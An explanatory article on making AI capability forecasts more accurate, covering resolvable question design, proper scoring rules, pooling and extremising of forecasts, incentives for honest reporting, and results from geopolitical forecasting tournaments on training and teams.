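# Improving the accuracy of AI capability forecasts within organisations

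## What a capability forecast is and how its accuracy is scored

A capability forecast is a stated probability, range or value for what an AI system will be able to do by a given date or at a given scale of training, such as "a 30% chance that some model released before July will find and exploit software flaws without human help". AI developers make such forecasts to plan safety work, governments make them to plan rules and spending, and companies that depend on AI make them to plan hiring and investment. Most methods for making forecasts more accurate come from older fields such as weather forecasting, intelligence analysis and economics. These methods include pooling many people's judgments, training forecasters, running prediction markets, and looking for flaws in a forecast before anyone acts on it. AI developers also extrapolate from small models to large ones, and researchers have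 begun to ask AI systems to make forecasts.

Suppose a laboratory's next model may be able to help an attacker break into computer networks. Monitoring tools and access controls take months to build, so the laboratory has to start before it has a model to test. If building them costs $2 million, and lacking them when the capability arrives costs $20 million in delay and damage, the expected cost of waiting is $20 million times the probability that the capability arrives. The laboratory should therefore start once that probability passes 10%. Forecasting 5% when the evidence supports 15% would lead the laboratory to wait when it should start, while the larger error of forecasting 60% when the evidence supports 90% would not affect the decision.

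*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and directed and checked by human researchers, describes how governments can also do harm by acting too late or too early. Late preparation leaves dangerous capabilities without safeguards, while premature rules burden small firms more than large ones and discourage research. The harm from premature rules is easier to overlook because nobody can count the research that didn't happen.

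### What forecasters try to predict

The simplest thing to forecast is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking them, and a forecaster can give a range for the best score at the end of the year. A timeline forecast instead specifies a capability and predicts when AI systems will reach it.

Developers also forecast a model's training error, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts text. They can check these forecasts as soon as the training run ends, but a low error alone does not show whether the model can break into a network. Forecasts of real-world effects, such as jobs lost or attacks carried out, depend on prices, laws and habits as well as on the model, so they can differ greatly from forecasts of capability. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans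 at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Some forecasts now use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, and it relates more directly to the work people do.

### Writing a question that someone can resolve

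A forecast can be scored only after its question has resolved, meaning that the outcome is known under rules written in advance. Those rules must state what counts as a yes, who decides, on what evidence and by what date.

Defining the terms of a forecast is laborious for AI. The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, mentions at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even computing operations per dollar is hard to define, because the count depends on the numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. The group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within two years, performed a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at that time. That definition works only while people outside the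 labs can find out how large the runs are.

The laboratory in the example faces the same choice. The question "Will the model be dangerous?" can't be resolved. It could instead ask "Will the model solve at least half of these 40 intrusion exercises, with ten attempts at each and this set of tools, in the security team's test before 1 March?" That question can be resolved, but a model could fail the exercises and still help a real attacker. A question always loses some relevance when it is made more precise, and a good question writer decides how much to give up by considering the decision the forecast is meant to inform.

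Even carefully written forecasting questions can be flawed. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), language models generated 1,499 questions, and professional forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample without reservation. A human expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found three that needed to be annulled, one of which the automated resolver had caught. About 29% of all the questions resolved yes, close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Forecasters use a figure like this, called a base rate, as a starting estimate because it shows how often similar events have happened.

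### Calibration, discrimination and proper scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 30% on a hundred questions and about thirty of them resolve yes, she is calibrated. Anyone could be roughly calibrated on Metaculus by answering 30% to every question, because roughly that share resolve yes, but those forecasts would not separate likely events from unlikely ones. Useful forecasts also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

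The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The average over many questions equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) attributes this kind of decomposition to proper scores in general. If a share *b* of the questions resolves yes, the uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). When that share is 30%, the uncertainty is 0.21, which is also the score for always answering 30%. A score of 0.20 on such questions therefore reflects almost no skill, even though it is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

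Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*. Her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she states 70% and 0.30 if she states 100%. If the penalty were the plain difference, these figures would be 0.42 and 0.30, so she would do better by exaggerating. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define a score as proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

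The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Using natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave it 50% receives a penalty of 0.69, one who gave it 2% receives 3.9, and one who called it impossible receives an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, the largest possible penalty is 1.

Forecasts of a number need a different score, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible threshold, the scorer computes the Brier penalty on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome falling at or below it, then adds up the penalties. As *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) notes, the result is in the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. If a model scores 70 on a benchmark, a forecaster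 who predicted exactly 50 has a CRPS of 20 points. A forecaster who gave even chances to 50 and 70 was off by 0.5 at every threshold between them, so their CRPS is 0.5² × 20 = 5 points.

The CRPS therefore rewards forecasts that put probability near the actual outcome, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the probability density at that outcome. Managers who insist on a single number should specify whether they want, for example, the mean or the median, because the two can be years apart when forecasting a capability's arrival date. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that squared error suits a forecast of the mean and absolute error suits a forecast of the median.

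### Two forecasters and a baseline

In an invented example, Mira and Tom each answer five questions about whether a model will have certain dangerous capabilities by December. The baseline is a rule that always answers 30%.

| Question | Outcome | Mira | Penalty | Tom | Penalty | Baseline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 98% | 0.0004 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 2 | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 2% | 0.9604 | 30% | 0.49 |
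| 3 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 2% | 0.0004 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 4 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0004 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 5 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0004 | 30% | 0.09 |
| **Mean Brier score** | | | **0.198** | | **0.192** | | **0.250** |
| **Mean logarithmic score** | | | **0.588** | | **0.799** | | **0.696** |

On the Brier score, Tom narrowly beats Mira, and both beat the baseline. On the logarithmic score, Tom comes last, behind the baseline, because of the 2% he gave on question 2. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an organisation has to choose its score according to the mistakes it most needs to avoid.

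If each question stood for a separate safeguard project with the costs above, a laboratory that followed Tom's forecasts would build one safeguard and lack another that it needed, at a total cost of $22 million. If it followed Mira's forecasts or the baseline, it would build all five safeguards for $10 million. Mira's better scores would therefore save no money over the baseline at a 10% threshold. They would save money at a threshold of, say, 35%, where her forecasts and the baseline lead to different choices.

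Five questions are also weak evidence of forecasting skill. If question 2 had resolved no, Tom's mean Brier score would have been a nearly perfect 0.0004. *Kairosis* (2024) covers 650 Metaculus questions on which individual forecasts averaged 0.179 and the median forecast on each question averaged 0.138. Establishing a gap of a few hundredths requires many questions, and every forecaster must answer the same ones.

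### Why timeline forecasts resist scoring

Timeline forecasters have few questions on which they can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. When the institute reviewed the accuracy of the answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues stress that there are no resolved forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

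A partial remedy is to split a date forecast into yes/no questions, one for each year-end, and score each as its date passes. But the date the capability arrives determines every answer, so ten answers provide far less evidence than ten independent tests. Answers about different capabilities are also correlated, because faster chips or a better training method can make yes more likely for all of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster can exploit such correlations. If an election is at even odds, she can pick a winner and answer every other political question as if that candidate had won. Half the time she scores very well, which gives her a much better chance of coming first than a calibrated rival has. Similarly, after a year of fast AI progress, the top-ranked forecaster may be someone who answered every question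 as if progress were certain to be fast.

Rare events mislead in the opposite direction. *Hurdles* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. In each year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who says 2% receives a small penalty, and one who says zero receives none. The chance of twenty such years in a row is about two in three, so the forecaster who says zero will usually score better over twenty years despite being wrong about the risk.

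The target of a capability forecast can also change. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift survey answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test could barely distinguish between them. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, a forecasting question may resolve yes even though the model lacks the capability. A laboratory that acts on a warning can also prevent the predicted outcome, so a useful forecast gets a bad score.

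### Substitutes for an outcome

Some organisations cannot wait for long-range forecasts to resolve, so they score the most natural substitute, short-range questions on the same subject. They ask about next year's benchmarks, then trust the most accurate forecasters about 2035. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so it could not use the short-run results to decide whose long-run view to believe. Nobody can yet test whether short-run skill helps over long periods. *Hurdles* gives a reason for doubt, suggesting that short-range forecasters learn to assume that things change slowly, which is a good habit over six months and possibly a bad one over ten years.

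A forecaster's internal consistency can be checked before any outcome is known. For example, giving a capability a 40% chance of arriving by 2028 and 30% by 2030 is inconsistent, because anything that arrives by 2028 has also arrived by 2030. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such checks, including whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could lock in by betting against the forecaster. Across a range of language models, results on some checks, notably those involving conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with Brier scores on resolved questions, while results on others had little relation to those scores. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent improved results on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on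 other checks, and did not make the forecasts more accurate. Consistency therefore looks useful for spotting careless forecasters but poor as a target, since a perfectly consistent set of dates can still be wrong by twenty years.

The most ambitious substitute is to score forecasters against each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

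To test the idea, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a little under four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes, a second competed for prizes for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On a standardised error measure where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third, so trying to match the panel worked about as well as trying to predict the outcomes. The first group did somewhat better than the second on another measure, which used the forecasters' whole ranges. But that measure took the squared distance of every stated percentile from the outcome, so it favoured narrow ranges and was not a proper score for them.

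The result supports less than it first appears to, because the participants did not predict each other and the superforecasters in the study were offered a prize for accuracy on the real outcomes. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore classes the set-up as closer to scoring against a proxy than to reciprocal scoring, and leaves open whether the method works elsewhere. A panel forecasting AGI dates would lack that incentive, because there would be no outcome to score it against.

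Karger and colleagues acknowledge that groups can go wrong in several ways. If everybody expects a lazy guess from everybody else, a lazy guess scores best. Friends in opposite groups can collude. A forecaster also has reason to ignore evidence that she thinks the others lack. They recommend large groups to reduce this last problem. If each person in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 59% in a group of five but only 0.5% in a group of 50. In a small laboratory, an engineer who alone knows that a training run has gone unusually well would earn a better score by leaving that out of her forecast.

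## Why combining forecasts reduces error, and when it does not

An organisation that collects several forecasts of the same thing can pick one to trust or combine them, which forecasters call aggregation. The simplest way to combine them is to take the average. The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, however unskilled the forecasters are. The average can still be less accurate than the best individual forecast, and averaging doesn't remove an error that every forecaster makes.

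### The error identity

Suppose several people forecast a benchmark score. Call one person's forecast *x*, the mean of all the forecasts *m*, and the actual score *y*. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the forecast to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome:

*x* − *y* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *y*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *y*) + (*m* − *y*)²

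Now average each term over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because distances from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives the identity:

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*x* − *y*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If three people forecast that a model will score 40, 60 and 80, and it scores 70, their squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The average forecast is 60, and the forecasts' squared distances from it are 400, 0 and 400, so their variance is 266.7. Subtracting this from 366.7 gives 100, the squared error of the average forecast.

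Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Machine-learning researchers call it the ambiguity decomposition, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in the 1990s. The identity also holds for Brier scores, since they are squared errors.

More disagreement can make a group's average less accurate, although Page's name for the identity can suggest that a group should seek disagreement for its own sake. If the first forecaster had said 10 instead of 40, the variance would have risen from 266.7 to 866.7, and the squared error of the average from 100 to 400. A wild forecast increases both terms on the right of the identity, and here it increases the average squared error more than the variance. Romaniega (2023) criticises arguments for diversity that overlook this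 asymmetry.

The identity also doesn't mean that a good forecaster should give up her own view, and the essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* argues against reading it that way. In the first example, the forecasts of 60 and 80 were each off by 10, and so was the average forecast. Averaging protects an organisation that doesn't know whom to trust. If it has good reason to think one forecaster is much better than the rest, it may do better to follow her.

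*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster holds for any strictly convex error measure, not only squared error. Roughly, a measure is strictly convex if each further step away from the truth adds more to the error than the last. The advantage can disappear on other measures, such as whether a forecast lands within five points of the outcome. If three people forecast 68, 72 and 100 and the actual score is 70, two of them succeed on that measure, but their average of 80 fails.

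### Pooling formulas

The mean is one of several ways to combine probabilities. The median is the middle forecast. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Another method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90%, the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 9. Their product is 31.5, and its cube root is 3.16, which corresponds to a probability of 76.0%. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5 before converting back gives 84.9%.

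| Formula | 60%, 70%, 90% | 2%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.3% | 59.4% |
| Median | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Trimmed mean (dropping the highest and lowest) | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, to the power 1.5 | 84.9% | 54.9% |

One person in the second group says 2%. If she mistyped 20%, the median and the trimmed mean reduce the effect of the error. If she has seen a test in which the model failed completely, those two formulas nearly discard the best evidence in the group, and the geometric mean of odds makes the most use of it. Somebody should ask her which is the case before pooling the forecasts, because it can't be worked out from the numbers alone.

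When the evidence supports a probability near 0% or 100%, taking the mean can pull the combined forecast too far towards the middle of the scale. Suppose the evidence supports 99%, and three people forecast 95%, 99% and 99.8%. The first and third are wrong by the same factor in odds, in opposite directions. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both 99%, but the mean is 97.9%, because the low forecast is 4 percentage points below 99% and the high one is only 0.8 above it.

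The mean is more suitable when nobody knows which expert to believe, as the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a capability at 4% because she thinks it requires a new training method, and another says 20% because he thinks a larger model will be enough. If a laboratory considers the two theories equally likely to be right, the probability is the mean, 12%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.3%. At the costs in the earlier example, building safeguards pays off above 10%, so the laboratory would build them if it used the mean but not if it used the geometric mean of odds.

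The benefit of combining forecasts also depends on the scoring rule. On the Brier score, the mean of 60%, 70% and 90% beats the average forecaster by the variance of the forecasts, 0.016, whether or not the event happens. On the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds beats the average forecaster by 0.049 in both cases, while the mean beats it by 0.153 if the event doesn't happen but only 0.014 if it does. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves the general result that the pooling formula matched to the score, so that its advantage is the same whatever happens, has the largest guaranteed advantage over the average forecaster.

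### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

Raising the odds to a power above 1 is a form of extremising, or moving a combined probability away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for extremising in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One is the end-of-scale error just described. The other applies to every formula in the table. A forecaster who knows she is missing evidence will sensibly stay closer to 50% than her own evidence suggests. If her colleagues hold the missing evidence, the group has less reason for caution than any of its members.

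Suppose three people start from even odds, each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each ends up at 60%. If the pieces are independent given the outcome, someone who had all three would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach 77.1%. The average of the forecasts is still 60%, so it should be extremised (moved away from 50%) by raising its odds to the power 3. But if all three people read the same report, they share one piece of evidence and 60% is already correct. Extremising to 77.1% would then raise the expected Brier penalty from 0.240 to 0.269. The right power therefore lies between 1 and the number of forecasters, depending on how much their evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) derives the best amount of extremising from that overlap.

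Baron and colleagues illustrated the theory with 80 two-option questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. For the median forecast, the power that gave the best Brier score was 1.78 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question and 2.34 among the others. This fits the idea that people hold back less when they feel they are missing less evidence. The researchers chose each power to fit those same questions, so an organisation can't assume the same values would work on its own questions.

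When forecasters have seen some of the same evidence, the right correction can even be to make their average less extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) models experts who estimate the probability that a borrower will default after each sees two past loans. If every default rate is equally likely at the start, an expert who has seen *d* defaults in *n* loans should estimate a probability of (*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose one expert saw two defaults and estimates 75%, while the other saw one and estimates 50%, so their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right estimate is 66.7%, more extreme than the average. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. Two of three loans then defaulted, and the right estimate is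 60%, less extreme than the average.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue for measuring extremeness from the base rate instead of from 50%. This matters for dangerous capabilities, which may be unlikely to appear in any one period. Suppose the base rate is 30% and three people with separate evidence each say 40%. Each has found reasons to go above the base rate, and combining their evidence gives 61.7%. Raising the odds of their average to the power 1.5, which pushes it away from 50%, would instead lower it to 35.2%.

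Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study how much a rule for combining forecasts is guaranteed to improve on the base rate when nobody knows how the experts' evidence overlaps. They express this as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence could achieve. With five experts, the guaranteed share is 20% for trusting one at random, 34% for averaging, and 41% for extremising, which means moving the average further from a known base rate. They extremise by multiplying the distance between the average and the base rate by a constant that approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. In their opening example, economic growth has averaged 3% and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average forecast is 1.3%, and multiplying its distance from 3% by 1.73 gives an extremised forecast of about 0.1%.

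These guarantees depend on each further piece of evidence improving the forecast less than the one before. Neyman and Roughgarden give a counterexample in which two experts each see the result of a separate fair coin toss and must forecast whether the results differ. Each can only say 50%, and no formula can improve on two forecasts of 50%, although the experts would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Even when the condition holds, no single constant is best both for experts with separate evidence and for experts with identical evidence. A team that has just reviewed the same test results together should use its average without adjusting it.

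### Bias, noise and partial information

Forecasters can disagree because they have different evidence or because they interpret the same evidence differently, and they can agree and still be wrong. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to separate three sources of error. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is variation in judgments that is unrelated to the outcome, as when someone gives a higher figure after hearing irrelevant good news. Partial information means the forecaster has seen only some of the relevant evidence, which limits how well she can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, even if she is perfectly calibrated.

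*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to tournament forecasts and found that averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Among untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, the reduction in noise improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07, but greater bias and the loss of information worsened it by about 0.02. Bias increased largely because averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%. Information was lost because an average treats all disagreement as noise. If nine engineers say 30% and a tenth, who has just watched the AI model succeed, says 95%, the average is only 36.5%.

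Page gives a formula for the expected squared error of an average of *n* forecasts:

bias² + variance/*n* + covariance × (*n* − 1)/*n*

Covariance measures how much the forecasters' errors move together across questions. Only the middle term shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Suppose some benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data, so the internal results that every engineer at a laboratory relies on overstate how the model will score on a fresh test by 10 points. Each engineer's forecast also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points, a variance of 225. One engineer's forecast has an expected squared error of 100 + 225 = 325. Averaging ten forecasts reduces this to 100 + 22.5 = 122.5, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 100 + 2.25 = 102.25. If a critic discovers the leak and persuades the first ten engineers to subtract 10 points, the expected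 squared error of their average falls to 22.5, a much larger improvement than adding ninety engineers would bring.

The assumption that colleagues' errors are independent is probably too optimistic. Internal results may be too high on one benchmark and too low on another, and everyone who relies on them will err in the same direction on each. If half of the engineers' variance comes from such shared errors, the covariance is 112.5 and the expected squared error for ten people is 223.75. Adding more colleagues could never bring it below 212.5. Their close agreement would give a manager false confidence, because the identity's variance term measures only how much they disagree with each other.

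Critique can reduce bias if the critic brings something the group lacks, such as a base rate or a result from outside the laboratory. A critic who relies on the same internal results will probably share the group's bias. Critique can also reveal private evidence, like that of the tenth engineer, and it can reduce noise by making people explain why they read the same evidence differently. Better data adds information and can remove a bias caused by faulty measurement, but people's forecasts will still vary when they turn the new data into probabilities.

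Satopää and colleagues recommend giving forecasters a common set of information before averaging, so that most of the remaining disagreement is noise. They cite an electronics company where one team gathered information from units such as finance, operations and marketing, then asked every unit to base its demand forecast on the combined information. For long-range questions, on which few people have private evidence, they suggest giving forecasters a base rate before averaging. This is sensible advice for timeline forecasts, but it makes everyone depend on the common information. In the leak example, circulating the internal results more widely would spread the 10-point error to anyone who had avoided it.

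### What forecasters are rewarded for

All of these methods rely on people reporting what they believe. Paying everyone according to a proper score gives them an incentive to do this, but *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan, 2021) shows that a single prize for the best score can remove that incentive. Suppose ten colleagues all believe that an event has a 70% chance. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 80% instead, her expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.22, but her chance of winning rises to 70% because she comes first whenever the event happens.

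Her colleagues then have a reason to raise their forecasts further. If all ten reach 100%, they tie again, and one of them can raise her chance of winning from 10% to 30% by giving a lower forecast. The organisation would see widely different forecasts from ten people who hold the same belief.

A lottery can restore honesty if each forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with her score, because she then maximises her chance by maximising her expected score. Witkowski and colleagues propose two ways to award a single prize while keeping forecasters honest. The first gives the most accurate forecaster the best chance of winning. The second becomes almost certain to pick the best forecaster as the number of events grows, but it keeps forecasters honest only if learning about one event would not change their beliefs about the others. That condition often fails for questions about AI capabilities,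 because their answers are correlated.

Managers can create the opposite problem by punishing visible errors. Suppose a manager reprimands anyone whose forecast falls on the wrong side of 50%. An analyst who thinks an event is 90% likely has a 10% chance of a reprimand if she says so, and none if she says 50% or calls the event "a real possibility". When forecasting a benchmark score, she is safest giving a range from 0 to 100. If she believes a dangerous capability has a 3% chance of arriving but says 50%, the laboratory in the earlier example will spend $2 million on safeguards to avoid an expected loss of $0.6 million. A manager can remove the incentive by judging people on their average proper score over many questions, so that a vague answer worsens their score and a single miss does not decide the judgment.

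Incentives also affect how to pool the answers. If employees all hedge because they fear the same manager, their forecasts share a bias towards 50%, which averaging preserves and extremising may reduce. Forecasts from a winner-takes-all contest may already be too extreme. Baron and colleagues report that for some sets of forecasts the best power was below 1, which moves the average back towards 50%. This was presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme.

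## Experiments on training, teams, prediction markets and weighting

The largest experiments on these methods come from forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and sent IARPA a combined forecast on every open question each day. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that one group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

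The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 people to one of three training conditions (none, probability or scenarios) and one of four ways of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some joined online teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree, and their average age was 36. They received $150 for the year regardless of accuracy, and leaderboards showed who was doing best.

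A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. IARPA chose questions that mattered to US policy and would generally resolve within a year, and it avoided events it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters picked the questions they wanted to answer and could change their forecasts until each question closed.

The tournament used Brier's original score, which adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question this is twice the usual Brier score, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

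### What an hour of training covered

The training changed from year to year but never took more than about an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers all four years and lists the ten principles that made up the training by the third year. Six concern probability, including comparison classes, updating and post-mortems. The other four concern politics, such as knowing who holds power and what they want.

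Suppose a forecaster has to say on 1 July whether any AI model will solve half of a laboratory's 40 intrusion exercises by the end of December. She first looks for a base rate. If models solved half the exercises within six months on 4 of 12 comparable tests, she starts at 33%.

She can then split the question into parts. The first year's scenario training taught decision trees, which also split questions this way, although splitting was not one of the ten principles. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer releases a stronger model in time, and a 50% chance that such a model would pass. If no stronger model appears, she gives existing models a 5% chance of passing with better tools. The total is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 41%. The training also recommended averaging several estimates, and the average of 33% and 41% is 37%.

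After that she updates her forecast in proportion to the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose she hears a rumour that a new model is good at hacking, and thinks she would be 1.2 times as likely to hear it if the answer will be yes than if it will be no. Multiplying her odds by 1.2 moves her forecast from 37% to 41%. Many people would move much further on exciting news. She also lowers her forecast as time passes without a result. If the chance per month is constant, a 33% chance over six months falls to about 18% after three months with no result.

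A forecaster can do all this well and still get a terrible score. For one question, forecasters estimated the probability of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of roughly 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a confrontation. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

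In the last step, the post-mortem, the forecaster reviews a resolved question to find out what she missed. One bad score doesn't show that her method was wrong, so she has to check whether the evidence available at the time supported a different forecast.

### Effects of training and teams

Training improved scores in all four years. *Developing expert political judgment* compares volunteers who worked alone with and without probability training:

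| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

After adjustment for the difficulty of the questions people chose, the gains from training are about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of the forecasters' average scores, which is a lot for an hour of training. However, the comparison excludes anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, and people who dropped out of the trained group may have differed from those who dropped out of the untrained group. Experience did not replace training, since returning forecasters did not score significantly better than new ones.

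It is much less clear which part of the training helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained by comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, against 0.37 for trained forecasters who ticked no boxes and 0.49 for the untrained group. But the researchers did not assign principles at random, so forecasters may have used comparison classes more often on easier questions. The scores for other principles can mislead too. Forecasts explained by post-mortems averaged 1.04, far worse than the untrained group's, probably because people write post-mortems after bad forecasts.

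Teams had a larger effect than training. Mellers and colleagues give these second-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

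Team members shared news articles and debated their reasons, but each gave a separate forecast and they didn't have to agree. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see the spread of other forecasts forecast more accurately than those who couldn't, and teams were more accurate still. The teams had also been taught how to give useful criticism and explain a forecast, so an organisation that forms teams without this training is not repeating the experiment.

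Training seems to have helped mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork by raising accuracy. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years and compared how sure people were of the outcome they thought most likely with how often they were right. Untrained people working alone were 64.9% sure on average and right 60.7% of the time. Training lowered confidence by about 1.5 percentage points and raised the share of correct answers by less than one point. Working in a team raised the share of correct answers by about two points. Training and teamwork together reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3 points to 0.7.

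### Grouping the top performers

For the second year, the project put 60 of the best first-year forecasters into five separate teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores in the table are far ahead of everyone else's, but this part of the study was not a randomised experiment. The project did not leave similar top forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the lead came from choosing these people and how much from putting them together.

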